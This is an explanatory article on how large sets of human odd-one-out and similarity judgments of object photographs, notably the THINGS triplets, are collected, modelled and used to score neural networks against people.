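# Large-scale human similarity judgments of object images: how they are collected and used to compare models

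## What a triplet judgment is and how a model is scored against one

Human similarity judgments are people's answers to questions about which things seem alike. Psychologists use them to study how the mind organises objects, which they can't observe directly. Since 2019, researchers have collected millions of these judgments about photographs of everyday objects, mostly from paid online workers. They use the judgments to map how people see objects and to test whether neural networks that process images group those objects as people do.

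In a triplet trial, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, give the example of a cat, a dog and a candelabra, where the obvious answer is the candelabra. That answer marks the cat and the dog as the closest of the three possible pairs, but it does not establish that they are similar in any absolute sense. If a wolf replaced the candelabra, the person may well pair the dog with the wolf. Other triplets have no obvious answer. Given a knife, a table and a candelabra, one person might pair the knife with the candelabra because both are metal, and another might pair the table with the candelabra because they stand on the floor or the sideboard.

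### Two ways to ask

A triplet is a set of three images judged together in one trial. In the odd-one-out task, a person picks the image least like the other two. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) used this task in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, with photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Their data was the beginning of what became the THINGS triplets. Workers saw the pictures without labels or captions and were told to consider all three possible pairs.

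Picking the odd one out in a triplet is equivalent to picking the most similar pair. An image's total similarity to the other two equals the sum of all three pairwise similarities minus the similarity of the pair that excludes it. The image with the lowest total, the odd one out, is therefore always the one left out of the most similar pair.

The other common format is the reference-based choice, which psychologists call two-alternative forced choice. One image is the reference, and the person decides which of two others is more like it. If the cat is the reference, the options are the dog and the candelabra. This format suits cases where one image is the natural standard. For example, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, showed people an image and two altered versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original.

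An odd-one-out choice gives more information than a reference-based one. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023) explain the difference in terms of distances in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*. Choosing the candelabra as the odd one out implies two inequalities: the cat is closer to the dog than to the candelabra, and the dog is closer to the cat than to the candelabra. If the cat is the reference, choosing the dog as more similar implies only the first. Neither format shows how large the differences in distance are or which feature decided the choice. The odd-one-out answer also doesn't show whether the cat or the dog is closer to the candelabra, and the reference-based answer leaves open how close the dog and the candelabra are to each other.

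Victor and colleagues state that one odd-one-out answer can be read as two reference-based answers only if each comparison is independent of the context in which the person makes it. This is a strong condition, given how much a third image can change what people notice.

Only the reference-based format can reveal violations of symmetry, the assumption in most models that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. Suppose people mostly choose B over C when given image A, C over A when given B, and A over B when given C. Then A–B is shorter than A–C, B–C is shorter than A–B, and A–C is shorter than B–C, which is impossible if distances are symmetric. Victor and colleagues use patterns of this kind to test whether similarity is symmetric. The odd-one-out task cannot reveal such violations because it gives no image a special role.

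However, a reference may distort the judgment. In *VICE*, Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) suggest that a person might focus on the reference's most prominent feature and choose whichever candidate has more of it. With no reference, a person has to compare three pairs, and a single feature is less likely to settle all of them. This is plausible, but they offer it as speculation and report no experiment that isolates the effect.

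### Why choices instead of ratings

A simpler survey would ask people to rate the similarity of the cat and the dog from 0 to 10, but one person's 6 may be another person's 8. A choice among three images removes most of this problem, because everyone has the same three options and nobody has to agree on what a 6 means. People also don't need conscious access to a degree of similarity, which Muttenthaler and colleagues list as another advantage in their work on network alignment. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) collected about a million odd-one-out votes on generated images, and used relative comparisons because people find it hard to give image pairs consistent scores.

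A rating of a single pair also requires people to imagine a context for the comparison. In a triplet, the third image provides that context. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a tomato and a glass of milk, which are both food but differ in nearly every other way. If the third image is a table, people may group the tomato with the milk. If it is wine, they may group the milk with the wine because both are drinks. Alongside a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because a person can throw either.

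So each answer is about a pair in the context of a third object. To estimate similarity in general, researchers average over many third objects. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, argue that with a broad set of third objects the average approximates a context-independent similarity. If every third object were a food, the tomato and the milk would be paired much less often, and the average would describe similarity among foods.

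The task format also affects which features the judgments reflect. *What does perceived similarity measure?*, a 2025 conference presentation by Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, compared eight tasks with 100 online participants each. For photographs of natural objects, tasks that relied on response times mainly captured visual features, sorting tasks mainly captured meaning, and choice tasks captured both. These differences were smaller for more abstract shapes. A model that scores well against odd-one-out choices has therefore matched a mixture of visual features and meaning, and the score alone does not separate the two.

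### From images to numbers

To compare a model with these choices, researchers first need an embedding, which gives each image a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. A neural network's list can be the activity of the units in one of its layers when it processes the image. Researchers have to estimate the lists for people from their choices.

Real embeddings have dozens or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the first number measures how animal-like the object is and the second measures how much shiny metal the photograph shows. The cat gets (2, 0). The dog, an odd-looking breed with a metal tag on its collar, gets (1, 0.5). The candelabra gets (0, 1).

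The dot product measures the similarity of two lists by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. For the cat and the dog, that is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2.0. The cat and the candelabra get 0, and the dog and the candelabra get 0.5, only because of the collar. A similarity matrix is a table with one such value for every pair of images.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows, so that only their directions count. Here it gives about 0.89, 0 and 0.45, in the same order as before. The two measures can rank pairs differently. If the candelabra were five times as shiny, (0, 5), its dot product with the dog would rise to 2.5, higher than the dot product of the cat and the dog, but its cosine similarity with the dog would stay at 0.45. Muttenthaler and colleagues, in the alignment study, used cosine similarity for networks because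 it nearly always predicted human choices at least as well as the dot product. Zheng and colleagues kept the dot product for their model of human choices because it has no upper limit, so two objects can be similar enough that people group them whatever the third one is.

Researchers calculate a network's odd-one-out choice from its representations of the three images, without giving the network the question. They compute the three pairwise similarities, find the largest, and name the remaining image as the odd one out. In the example, the cat and the dog have the largest similarity, so the choice is the candelabra. The score is zero-shot if the researchers fit nothing to human judgments beforehand. For a reference-based choice, Fu and colleagues compute the distance from the reference to each of the two candidates, as one minus the cosine similarity, and choose the candidate with the smaller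 distance.

### The softmax choice rule

Taking the largest similarity gives one answer per triplet, but people shown the same triplet often differ. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat each answer as partly random. In their rule, the probability that a person picks a given pair as the most similar is proportional to the exponential of that pair's similarity. Dividing by the sum of the three exponentials makes the probabilities add up to one, a calculation known as the softmax:

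P(cat, dog) = exp(S_cat,dog) / [exp(S_cat,dog) + exp(S_cat,candelabra) + exp(S_dog,candelabra)]

With the similarities from the example, the three exponentials sum to 10.04.

| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Similarity | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | candelabra | 2.0 | 7.39 | 73.6% |
| cat, candelabra | dog | 0 | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| dog, candelabra | cat | 0.5 | 1.65 | 16.4% |

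The probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities, so adding 10 to all three similarities would not change them. The similarity between the cat and the dog is 1.5 higher than that between the dog and the candelabra, so the first pair is exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times as likely to be chosen.

The 73.6% could mean that each person chooses the cat and the dog about three times in four, or that about three-quarters of people always choose them and the rest never do. Zheng and colleagues pooled answers from many workers and deliberately did not separate randomness within a person's choices from variation between people.

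Some versions of the rule, including Wang and colleagues', divide every similarity by a positive number, called the temperature, before taking the exponential. A lower temperature raises the leading pair's probability without changing the ranking of the pairs. At a temperature of 0.5, the example's 73.6% rises to 93.6%; at 2 it falls to 54.3%. Cosine similarities need this adjustment more than dot products do because they lie between −1 and 1. Without a temperature, the leading pair's probability could not exceed about 79%.

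The rule converts the frequency of choices into a size for each similarity, which a single choice cannot provide. This conversion is an assumption that Victor and colleagues avoid. They suppose only that the option people choose more often is the closer one, because stretching or compressing all distances while keeping their order leaves every such comparison unchanged but can change how many dimensions a fitted map of the objects needs. Zheng and colleagues tried Euclidean distance instead of the dot product and found similar but slightly worse results, which suggests that their predictions do not depend on using the dot product.

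### Scoring the answers

Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model picks the same odd one out as the human. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applies this measure, with cosine similarity, to 162 models.

Random guessing scores 33.3% in the odd-one-out task, which has three options, and 50% in the reference-based task, which has two. Raw scores from the two formats are therefore not comparable. A model that scores 60% is almost 27 points above chance in the odd-one-out task and 10 points above chance in the reference-based task.

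Accuracy also ignores how much a model's largest similarity exceeds the other two, and how those two are ordered. The softmax rule keeps that information, which is why researchers use it to fit an embedding to choices, even if they report accuracy afterwards.

A model gives one answer per triplet, so it cannot score 100% when people disagree. If people split 70 to 30 on a triplet, the model can match at most 70% of them. The best possible score, called the noise ceiling, is therefore the share of people who give the most popular answer, averaged over triplets. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) estimates this ceiling for its own trials.

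Researchers can also score a model by comparing its similarity matrix with a human one, rather than trial by trial. To build the human matrix, they can take each pair of objects and divide the number of trials in which people grouped the two by the number in which both appeared. Zheng and colleagues did this for 48 objects, using all 17,296 possible triplets, so that each pair appeared with each of the 46 other objects. Hebart and colleagues calculate in the THINGS-data paper that covering every possible triplet of all 1,854 objects would take 1.06 billion judgments.

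Representational similarity analysis then correlates the human matrix with the model's matrix for the same images. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed the method for neuroscience, to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models whose parts do not correspond. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, explain that the method does not require deciding which unit in a network matches which brain cell or human concept. It compares systems only through their matrices of pairwise similarities (or dissimilarities, which work equally well), and these matrices have the same rows and columns whatever system produced them.

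The correlation often uses ranks. Suppose people group the cat with the dog in 90% of trials, the dog with the candelabra in 8% and the cat with the candelabra in 2%. The cosines for these pairs in the earlier example were 0.89, 0.45 and 0. The two sets of numbers differ, but the order of the pairs is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. Muttenthaler and colleagues used rank correlation in their alignment study for images that people had arranged on a screen by similarity, a task that produces distances between images rather than an odd one out for a model to match.

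## Ratings, arrangements and crowdsourced comparisons before 2019

Psychologists used similarity judgments to represent items as points in space decades before they had neural networks to compare the judgments with. Their main tool was multidimensional scaling, a family of methods that positions items so that the distances between them match a table of their dissimilarities as closely as possible. These positions form an embedding based only on people's judgments.

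### From a table to a map

Warren Torgerson set out the theory in 1952. His version, classical scaling, treats the dissimilarities as real distances. It squares them, centres the rows and columns of the table on zero and multiplies by −1/2. The result is a table of dot products, from which standard matrix algebra gives the coordinates.

Ratings are rarely that exact. In the early 1960s Roger Shepard and Joseph Kruskal developed a non-metric version that uses only the order of the dissimilarities. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, give Kruskal's measure of misfit, the stress, as

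stress = Σ (d_ij − g(δ_ij))² / Σ d_ij²

Here δ_ij is the judged dissimilarity of items i and j, d_ij is their distance on the map, and g is any function that preserves the order of the judgments. Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of the cat and the dog as 1, the dog and the candelabra as 7, and the cat and the candelabra as 9. A first map has these pairs at distances 2, 6 and 5, so the last two are in the wrong order. The closest values g can give while preserving the order are 2, 5.5 and 5.5, so the stress is 0.5/65, or about 0.008. The method then moves the points to reduce the stress, refits g, and repeats until the stress stops falling. It can get stuck on a map that no small move improves, even if a much better one exists.

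When Shepard mapped 14 colours by scaling similarity judgments, the colours formed a circle, although their wavelengths lie along a line. This is because people see violet, at the short-wavelength end, as similar to red, at the long-wavelength end.

### Tversky's objection and Nosofsky's reply

According to *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Amos Tversky rejected geometric models of similarity in 1977, arguing that people's judgments are asymmetric and depend on context. In such models, the distance between two objects is the same in both directions and does not change when a third object appears. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, illustrate the asymmetry with countries. People may judge North Korea to be similar to China because they think of leadership, but judge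 China to be less similar to North Korea because they think of size.

Robert Nosofsky's 1986 work kept the map but let context stretch or shrink its dimensions. With that change, geometric similarity can predict human judgments very well. In the earlier example, the dot product was 2.0 for the cat and the dog, and 0.5 for the dog and the candelabra, which share only some shininess. If the context makes shininess count five times as much, the dog and the candelabra rise to 2.5 and become the closest pair, although no object has moved. In 2026, researchers built the same idea into neural networks.

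Reweighting accounts for context more easily than for asymmetry, because within any one context a reweighted distance is still the same in both directions. It can account for the North Korea and China example only if the weights also depend on which country is the reference. That is a plausible reading of the example, but it adds considerably to the model.

### Rating every pair

The most direct way to fill the table is to have people rate every pair. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) used this method for six sets of 120 photographs each: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw two images from the same set and rated their similarity from 0 to 10. They earned two cents for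 every four pairs and could rate as many pairs as they liked, but none twice.

Each set has 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 pairs. Ten ratings per pair gives 71,400 ratings per set and 428,400 across all six sets, collected from more than 1,200 people. Each cell of a set's similarity matrix is the average of the ten ratings for one pair.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of images. Collecting ten ratings for every pair of the 1,854 objects in the THINGS triplets would take about 17 million ratings. Peterson and colleagues limited their total partly by pairing images only within the same set, so a chair was never compared with a carrot. Attarian and colleagues add that a rating also depends on the trials just before it, which makes absolute ratings noisier than relative choices.

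### Arranging images on a screen

Arranging pictures is faster than rating them in pairs, because moving one picture sets its distance to all the others at once. In *MM-MDS*, Hout, Goldinger and Brady (2014) used this method for a database of 240 categories with 16 or 17 photographs each, such as 17 coffee mugs. Participants saw one category at a time, laid out in rows. They dragged the pictures until the distances between them reflected how different the pictures looked, and the program recorded each pair's distance in pixels. The researchers estimate that the 136 pairs in a set of 17 pictures would take about 20 minutes to rate and under five to arrange.

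The drawback is that a screen is flat, so nobody can place four pictures on it at equal distances from one another, even if all four seem equally different. Hout and colleagues get around this partly by averaging over people. If one person arranges teddy bears by colour and another by posture, the combined data can support more than two dimensions. Researchers choose the number of dimensions by plotting the stress against it and looking for the "elbow", after which adding dimensions reduces the stress only slightly. For the teddy bears and the butterflies, the elbow was probably at three or four dimensions.

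Robbins, Hout and colleagues (2025), in *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database*, later extended the approach across categories. Their 1,200 images form 719,400 pairs, and showing every pair together at least three times took 4,563 screens of 36 pictures. They told participants to judge only appearance and ignore what the objects were, so the distances are not equivalent to those collected by asking about similarity in general.

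The multi-arrangement task, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Marieke Mur introduced in 2012, gets around the flat screen with repeated trials:

1. A person arranges all the images in a circular arena, with similar ones close together.
2. The program selects a subset for which the evidence is still weak, typically images that ended up crowded together, and shows only those.
3. The person spreads this subset over the whole arena, which leaves room for finer differences.
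4. The program rescales the new distances to match the earlier ones, combines them, and selects another subset.

The task ends when time runs out or the evidence is sufficient. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* used 128 images and ended the task once the evidence for every pair had passed a set threshold. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, gave people an hour to arrange 92 images. They completed 22 trials on average, with about 16 images in each trial after the first. This produced roughly 6,700 distances per person, but distances from the same screen constrain one another, so they carry less information than the same number of separate judgments.

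Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) collected an early set of judgments for *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* and compared people's arrangements of object images with brain activity. Two sets from 2019, one by Cichy and colleagues and one by King and colleagues, became common tests for neural networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues used both in their alignment study and report the size of each.

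| Dataset | Images | Task | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | six sets of 120 | pair ratings | over 1,200 |
| MM-MDS | 240 categories of 16 or 17 | single arrangement | 250, with 15 to 24 per category |
| Mur and colleagues | 96 | multi-arrangement | 16 |
| Cichy and colleagues | 118 | multi-arrangement | 20 |
| King and colleagues | two sets of 144 | multi-arrangement | 20 |

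Each of King's sets contains three photographs of each of 48 kinds of object. These datasets cover far fewer kinds of object than the 1,854 in THINGS, and MM-MDS has no comparisons between categories.

### Early comparisons with AlexNet and VGG

Peterson and colleagues tested the image classifiers AlexNet (2012), VGG (2014), GoogLeNet and ResNet. AlexNet and VGG had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. For each pair of images, the researchers took the dot product of the two images' activations in the network's final hidden layer. They then measured how much of the variation in human similarity ratings these dot products explained across all pairs.

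VGG did best, though it was only slightly ahead of the other classifiers, with 58% for animals, 51% for automobiles, 37% for the mixed set, 27% for fruits and for vegetables, and 19% for furniture. A map of the human ratings of animals showed clear clusters that were missing from VGG's map. Testing many more networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues later similarly found that architecture and size had almost no effect, but that the training data and objective did matter.

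Peterson and colleagues then gave each network feature a weight, fitted to the ratings:

s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk

Here f_ik is the value of feature k for image i, and w_k is its weight. They compare this to Nosofsky's reweighting of dimensions. The fitted weights raised VGG's scores to between 52% and 84%, but the test pairs could include images also used in the fitting. Testing only on new images is a better guide to how well the weights generalise. In that test, the scores were between 35% and 74%, and furniture dropped from 67% to 35%. Weights fitted to animals explained just 2% of the variation for furniture, but weights fitted to five sets together generalised much better to the sixth.

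Jozwik and colleagues compared AlexNet and VGG with people's arrangements of the 92 images. The networks predicted the arrangements better than feature-based models did, but not better than models based on object categories. This is consistent with the missing clusters in Peterson's maps.

Attarian and colleagues used 112,784 reference-based comparisons of bird photographs. VGG's unmodified features predicted 67.8% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Peterson's method predicted 78.0%, and the Attarian team's best model predicted 90.3%. That model had a full matrix of weights and allowed the similarity of X to Y to differ from that of Y to X, and the team took its result as support for Tversky's view that similarity can be asymmetric. But their symmetric model also prevented any direction in the feature space from counting negatively. The asymmetric model dropped both restrictions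 at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of asymmetry.

### Ordinal embedding and the crowd kernel

Non-metric scaling needs the order of all the pairwise dissimilarities, but ordinal embedding can work from a limited number of answers of the form "a is closer to b than to c". It searches for positions that agree with as many of these answers as possible. For 50 items on a plane, Haghiri and colleagues estimate that about 570 comparisons are enough, while sorting all 1,225 pairs for non-metric scaling would take about 12,570.

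Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, built an early system of this kind for online workers. "Kernel" is a machine-learning term for a similarity matrix. The program never processed the images themselves and had only an identification number for each. Its choice rule was

P(a is closer to b than to c) = (μ + δ_ac) / (2μ + δ_ab + δ_ac)

where δ is the squared distance between two items and μ is a positive constant. Suppose the squared distance is 1 from the cat to the dog and 3 from the cat to the candelabra. With μ close to zero, the probability of choosing the dog is 3/4. Doubling every distance on the map leaves this unchanged, because only the ratio matters. Since the size of the map is then arbitrary, fitting can become unstable, so the researchers added μ and kept every point at distance one from the origin.

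The procedure for a few hundred objects was as follows:

1. Workers compare each object with ten random pairs of other objects.
2. The program starts from random positions in three dimensions and adjusts them to make the workers' answers as probable as possible.
3. For each object, it selects a new pair whose answer should add the most information, and a worker answers.
4. It fits the positions again with all the answers so far, and repeats the selection, typically for 25 rounds.

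Tamuz and colleagues tried this on letters, flags, floor tiles and neckties, and found that 30 to 40 comparisons per object were enough. On a mixture of flags, tiles and ties, 22 comparisons per object, 12 of them selected by the program, did as well as 35 random ones. The positions also captured features that nobody had labelled. A simple classifier could use them to separate striped flags from unstriped ones without error, after the researchers had removed ambiguous flags.

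People agreed with one another much less consistently. Two people given the same random comparison chose the same answer 68% of the time for ties, 65% for tiles and 58% for letters, against 50% by chance. Some workers complained that they did not know what "similar" meant. For the ties, the instructions therefore described a shopper whose first choice was unavailable and asked for the best substitute. This made the task clearer but narrower.

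### Many comparisons per screen

Workers can provide several comparisons at once by selecting images from a grid. In *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014) showed workers a reference photograph of a food beside a grid of n others and asked them to select the k foods that would taste most similar to it. Each selected food is then treated as closer to the reference than each unselected one, which gives k(n − k) comparisons. Choosing 4 out of 16 took a median of 9.6 seconds and gave 48 comparisons, while choosing 1 out of 4 took 3.6 seconds and gave three.

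For 100 foods, the researchers collected 189,519 different comparisons for $158.30. They calculate that collecting the same number one at a time would have cost $2,627.63. Comparisons from the grid are less informative individually, because some foods are selected far more often than others and the map places the rest less precisely, but the larger number of comparisons more than made up for this. A map that cost $5.00 with single comparisons cost $0.75 with the 4-out-of-16 grid.

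Two details weaken that result. Wilber and colleagues generated the answers to the single comparisons from a map they had fitted to the grid data, rather than collecting them from workers. They also paid one cent per screen regardless of grid size, so the median worker earned $10.09 an hour on the smallest grid and $3.76 on the largest. If a single comparison takes about as long as the smallest grid, equal hourly pay would reduce the saving from nearly sevenfold to about two and a half times.

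They also tested the crowd kernel's method of selecting comparisons, but the results are unclear. They report no improvement over random selection in the text, but their table lists a lower error for this method for the same money, 0.403 against 0.477 for random selection.

### How many comparisons are enough

Haghiri and colleagues suggest starting with dn log n or 2dn log n comparisons for n items in d dimensions, and collecting more if the error keeps falling. Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion*, worked through an example with ten versions of a generated scene that varied along one dimension (n = 10, d = 1). With the natural logarithm, 2dn log n is about 46 comparisons, out of 360 possible.

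| Images | Pairs | All reference-based comparisons | 2dn log n, d = 1 | 2dn log n, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 360 | 46 | 138 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 485,100 | 921 | 2,763 |
| 1,854 | 1.7 million | 3.2 billion | 28,000 | 84,000 |

The proof behind the rule shows that a number of comparisons proportional to dn log n is enough to recover the positions with a small error, but it does not establish that the multiplier is 2. The base of the logarithm is also a choice. Haghiri and colleagues use base 2 in their examples, which would turn 46 into 66. *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019) cites proofs that, even with actively chosen comparisons, the number needed grows at least as fast as dn log n.

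The rule also assumes that the items fit in d dimensions and that the researcher knows d. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (2023) proves that satisfying every comparison can take at least n/2 dimensions for n items, or 50 for 100 images. A map with few dimensions therefore works only if people judge similarity by few properties or the researcher accepts some errors. Haghiri and colleagues recommend trying several values of d and keeping the smallest that predicts held-out answers acceptably.

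Even more comparisons are needed when answers disagree. Pettini and colleagues expected noisy answers because their images were so alike, so for each scene they collected 144 comparisons from each of at least 20 people. That is at least 2,880 answers per scene, more than 60 times the number the rule gives.

The rule also does not always require many fewer judgments than rating every pair. For ten images in one dimension, it gives about as many comparisons as there are pairs. For 1,854 objects in 50 dimensions, it gives about 1.4 million comparisons, compared with 1.7 million pairs.

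## How the THINGS odd-one-out dataset was collected, 2019 to 2023

The 1,854 objects in that calculation come from THINGS, a database of object photographs that researchers at the US National Institute of Mental Health compiled for psychology, neuroscience and computer vision. Largely the same group then paid online workers to pick the odd one out among photographs of these objects. They had published results from about 1.46 million choices by 2020 and released a set of 4.70 million in 2023.

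### From a word list to 1,854 objects

In most earlier studies, researchers picked the objects by hand, often to suit one hypothesis. For *THINGS*, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) instead started from a list of about 40,000 American English words and two-word expressions. Between 25 and 30 people had rated each entry from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), based on how directly the senses can experience what it names. Hebart and colleagues kept the nouns rated at least 4, then narrowed the list in three steps.

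| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Nouns rated 4 or higher | 8,671 words |
| Screening by hand | 3,397 words |
| Merging synonyms and separating meanings | 3,228 concepts |
| Naming test | 1,854 concepts |

The screening used more than 20 exclusion rules, which ruled out, for example, places (garden), people in particular roles (doctor), creatures nobody can photograph (dragon, dinosaur), internal organs (liver) and drinks that look alike without a label (whisky). The researchers also dropped objects that necessarily carry text, such as newspapers, so that nobody could identify a picture by reading it. They kept some things that are not strictly objects, including sand, coal and fingerprints.

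Next, raters matched each word to its meanings in WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. This merged "sofa" with "couch" and split "bat" into the animal and the sports equipment. Two raters worked on each word and agreed about 83% of the time, and a third settled the disagreements.

In the naming test, at least ten workers saw one photograph of each of the 3,228 concepts and typed what it showed. The researchers then removed 1,374 concepts. For 706 of these, people used a broader word, such as "bird" for a blue jay. For 630 the answers were inconsistent, and for the other 38, people named a whole object when the concept was one of its parts. A concept could stay if as few as three of ten workers gave the expected name, provided that no other name came up six times. Some of the 1,854 remaining concepts therefore have names that many people would not use for the photograph.

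### One photograph per object

THINGS contains 26,107 photographs, with at least 12 for each concept. The odd-one-out task used only one photograph per concept, the one from the naming test. The researchers cropped these photographs to squares and added white padding to the few that did not fit.

As a result, nobody can separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the photograph in these data. If the dog in the photograph wears a shiny metal tag, as in the earlier example, people may group it with the candelabra because of the tag, and the choice then counts as evidence about dogs. The background could also make two objects look alike. The photographs show objects against natural backgrounds because images of isolated objects may exaggerate the importance of shape.

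With several photographs per concept, researchers could check whether the tag or the animal was responsible. *Core dimensions of human material perception*, which applied triplet judgments to materials, allowed this kind of check because its dataset contains 600 photographs of 200 materials, an average of three each.

The final THINGS database includes only 1,663 of the 1,854 photographs that people judged. The researchers left out the other 191 because they were too small, although the database has other pictures of the same objects. For about one object in ten, a network tested only on database images is therefore given a different photograph from the one people saw. About 28% of all possible triplets include at least one of these objects. Researchers can avoid the mismatch by using the original photographs, which the database links to, as long as the links work.

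### Twenty trials for ten cents

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that Peterson and colleagues had used for their ratings. Workers saw three photographs side by side in a browser window and clicked on the odd one out. The next triplet appeared half a second later.

Workers received instructions to focus on the object, but no criterion for choosing the odd one out. A criterion would have fixed in advance which properties counted, as the shopping instructions did for neckties in the crowd-kernel study. THINGS workers had to find their own reason for each choice, and that reason could change from one triplet to the next.

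Each task had 20 triplets and paid $0.10. The THINGS-data paper by Hebart and colleagues reports a median response time of 2.8 seconds. At that speed a task takes a little over a minute, so the pay was roughly $5.40 an hour, compared with about $7.50 for the naming test. The low pay made the scale possible, as the 5,517,400 choices eventually collected cost about $27,600 in worker payments.

After the 20 triplets, workers could report their gender and ethnicity, and in the later rounds their age. They could then stop or do as many more tasks as they liked. Hebart and colleagues consider this an advantage because workers could leave when they lost motivation. However, the workers who did the most tasks also had the most influence on the pooled data. Workers made about 390 choices on average, but some presumably made many more.

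### Sampling under half a percent of the triplets

The number of possible triplets is

1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 / 6 ≈ 1.06 billion

After exclusions, the researchers had 4,574,059 choices for building and testing models, or 0.43% of that number. They covered pairs far more thoroughly, because each triplet contains three pairs and there are only about 1.72 million pairs in total:

3 × 4,574,059 / 1,717,731 ≈ 7.99

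Each pair of objects appeared in about eight triplets on average, almost always with a different third object. The researchers chose triplets at random but kept the number of appearances roughly equal across pairs. Every pair appeared at least once, and 98.48% appeared at least six times. With purely random draws, nearly 600 pairs would probably never have appeared, and only about 81% would have appeared at least six times.

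Eight answers are still too few to estimate a pair's similarity by counting. If people would group two objects in half of all contexts, eight trials could easily give anywhere from two to six groupings. A model therefore has to combine evidence across objects, and Zheng and colleagues used the overlap between objects to do this. For example, if people have already judged several tools alongside a pair of foods, those answers help predict how they would judge another tool with the same pair. Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the first analysis, calls the approach a gambit. It assumes that people compare the objects along far fewer than 1,854 dimensions.

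The 2dn log n rule from Haghiri and colleagues gives a rough check on the amount of data. With n = 1,854 objects and d = 66, the number of dimensions that Hebart and colleagues found, the rule gives about 1.84 million comparisons using natural logarithms, or 2.66 million using base-2 logarithms. The modelling data contain about 2.5 times as many choices as the first figure and 1.7 times as many as the second.

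That margin is only rough. Odd-one-out answers carry more information than the reference-based answers the rule is meant for, but disagreement between people raises the number of answers needed. The rule also assumes a map based on distances, while the model that produced the 66 dimensions uses dot products.

A more serious problem is that the estimate of d grew with the data. The first 1.45 million choices yielded 49 dimensions. For d = 49, the rule gives about 1.37 million comparisons, so the first dataset was large enough by this rule. But tripling the data raised the estimate to 66.

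### From 1.46 million choices to 4.70 million

In 2019, Zheng and colleagues had 1,450,119 choices left for modelling after removing 8.65% of those they had collected. The analysis published in 2020 used 1.46 million choices, which Riesenhuber says came from around 5,000 workers.

To decide how many more choices to collect, the researchers fitted their model to growing portions of the first dataset instead of using the 2dn log n rule. They increased the portions in steps of 100,000 choices and recorded how many dimensions the model found each time. A curve through these results levelled off at about 67.5 dimensions, with a 95% confidence interval from 62 to 75. The curve predicted about 66.5 dimensions at 4.5 to 5 million choices, and the team judged that collecting many more would not be worth the cost. They aimed for about 5 million and added 10% to allow for exclusions. Including the first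 stage, they collected 5,517,400 choices from 14,025 workers.

They checked the data in four batches and excluded a worker from a batch for any of these reasons:

- The worker was too fast in at least five tasks of 20 trials. In a task that counted as too fast, more than 25% of responses took under 0.8 seconds and more than 50% took under 1.1 seconds.
- The worker's responses over 200 or more trials were too repetitive, which meant that they fell outside the central 95% of the distribution.
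- The worker reported more than three different ages.

In a single task, the speed limits correspond to at least six responses under 0.8 seconds and at least eleven under 1.1 seconds. The age rule could apply only to the later rounds, because the first round did not collect participants' ages.

These exclusions removed 818,240 choices, or 14.83%, more than the 10% the team had allowed for. The remaining data, the THINGS triplets, consist of 4,699,160 choices by 12,340 workers.

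None of the rules depends on whether a worker's choices make sense. Someone who waited two seconds before each random click would probably pass all three, as would someone who rushed through four tasks and left. The repetition rule may have excluded some careful workers, because some honest responses will always fall outside the central 95%. The researchers took some of the criteria from their earlier work and adjusted others to balance data quality against the amount of data lost. Checking the answers themselves could have removed more noise, but risked excluding people who sincerely see unusual similarities.

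### The workers and the mix of objects

Of the 12,340 remaining workers, Hebart and colleagues count 6,619 as female, 4,400 as male and 56 as other, with 1,065 not reporting a gender. These numbers add up to 12,140, which is 200 short of the total. The mean age was 36.7 years, with a standard deviation of 11.9. Because 5,170 workers gave no age, these figures describe only 58% of the workers, and comparisons between age groups have to rely mainly on the later rounds.

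Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of any country's population. A model that predicts the THINGS triplets well matches these workers' pooled choices, but not necessarily those of any one worker. The average worker contributed about 380 of the remaining choices, far too few to map how that person alone judges similarity among the 1,854 objects.

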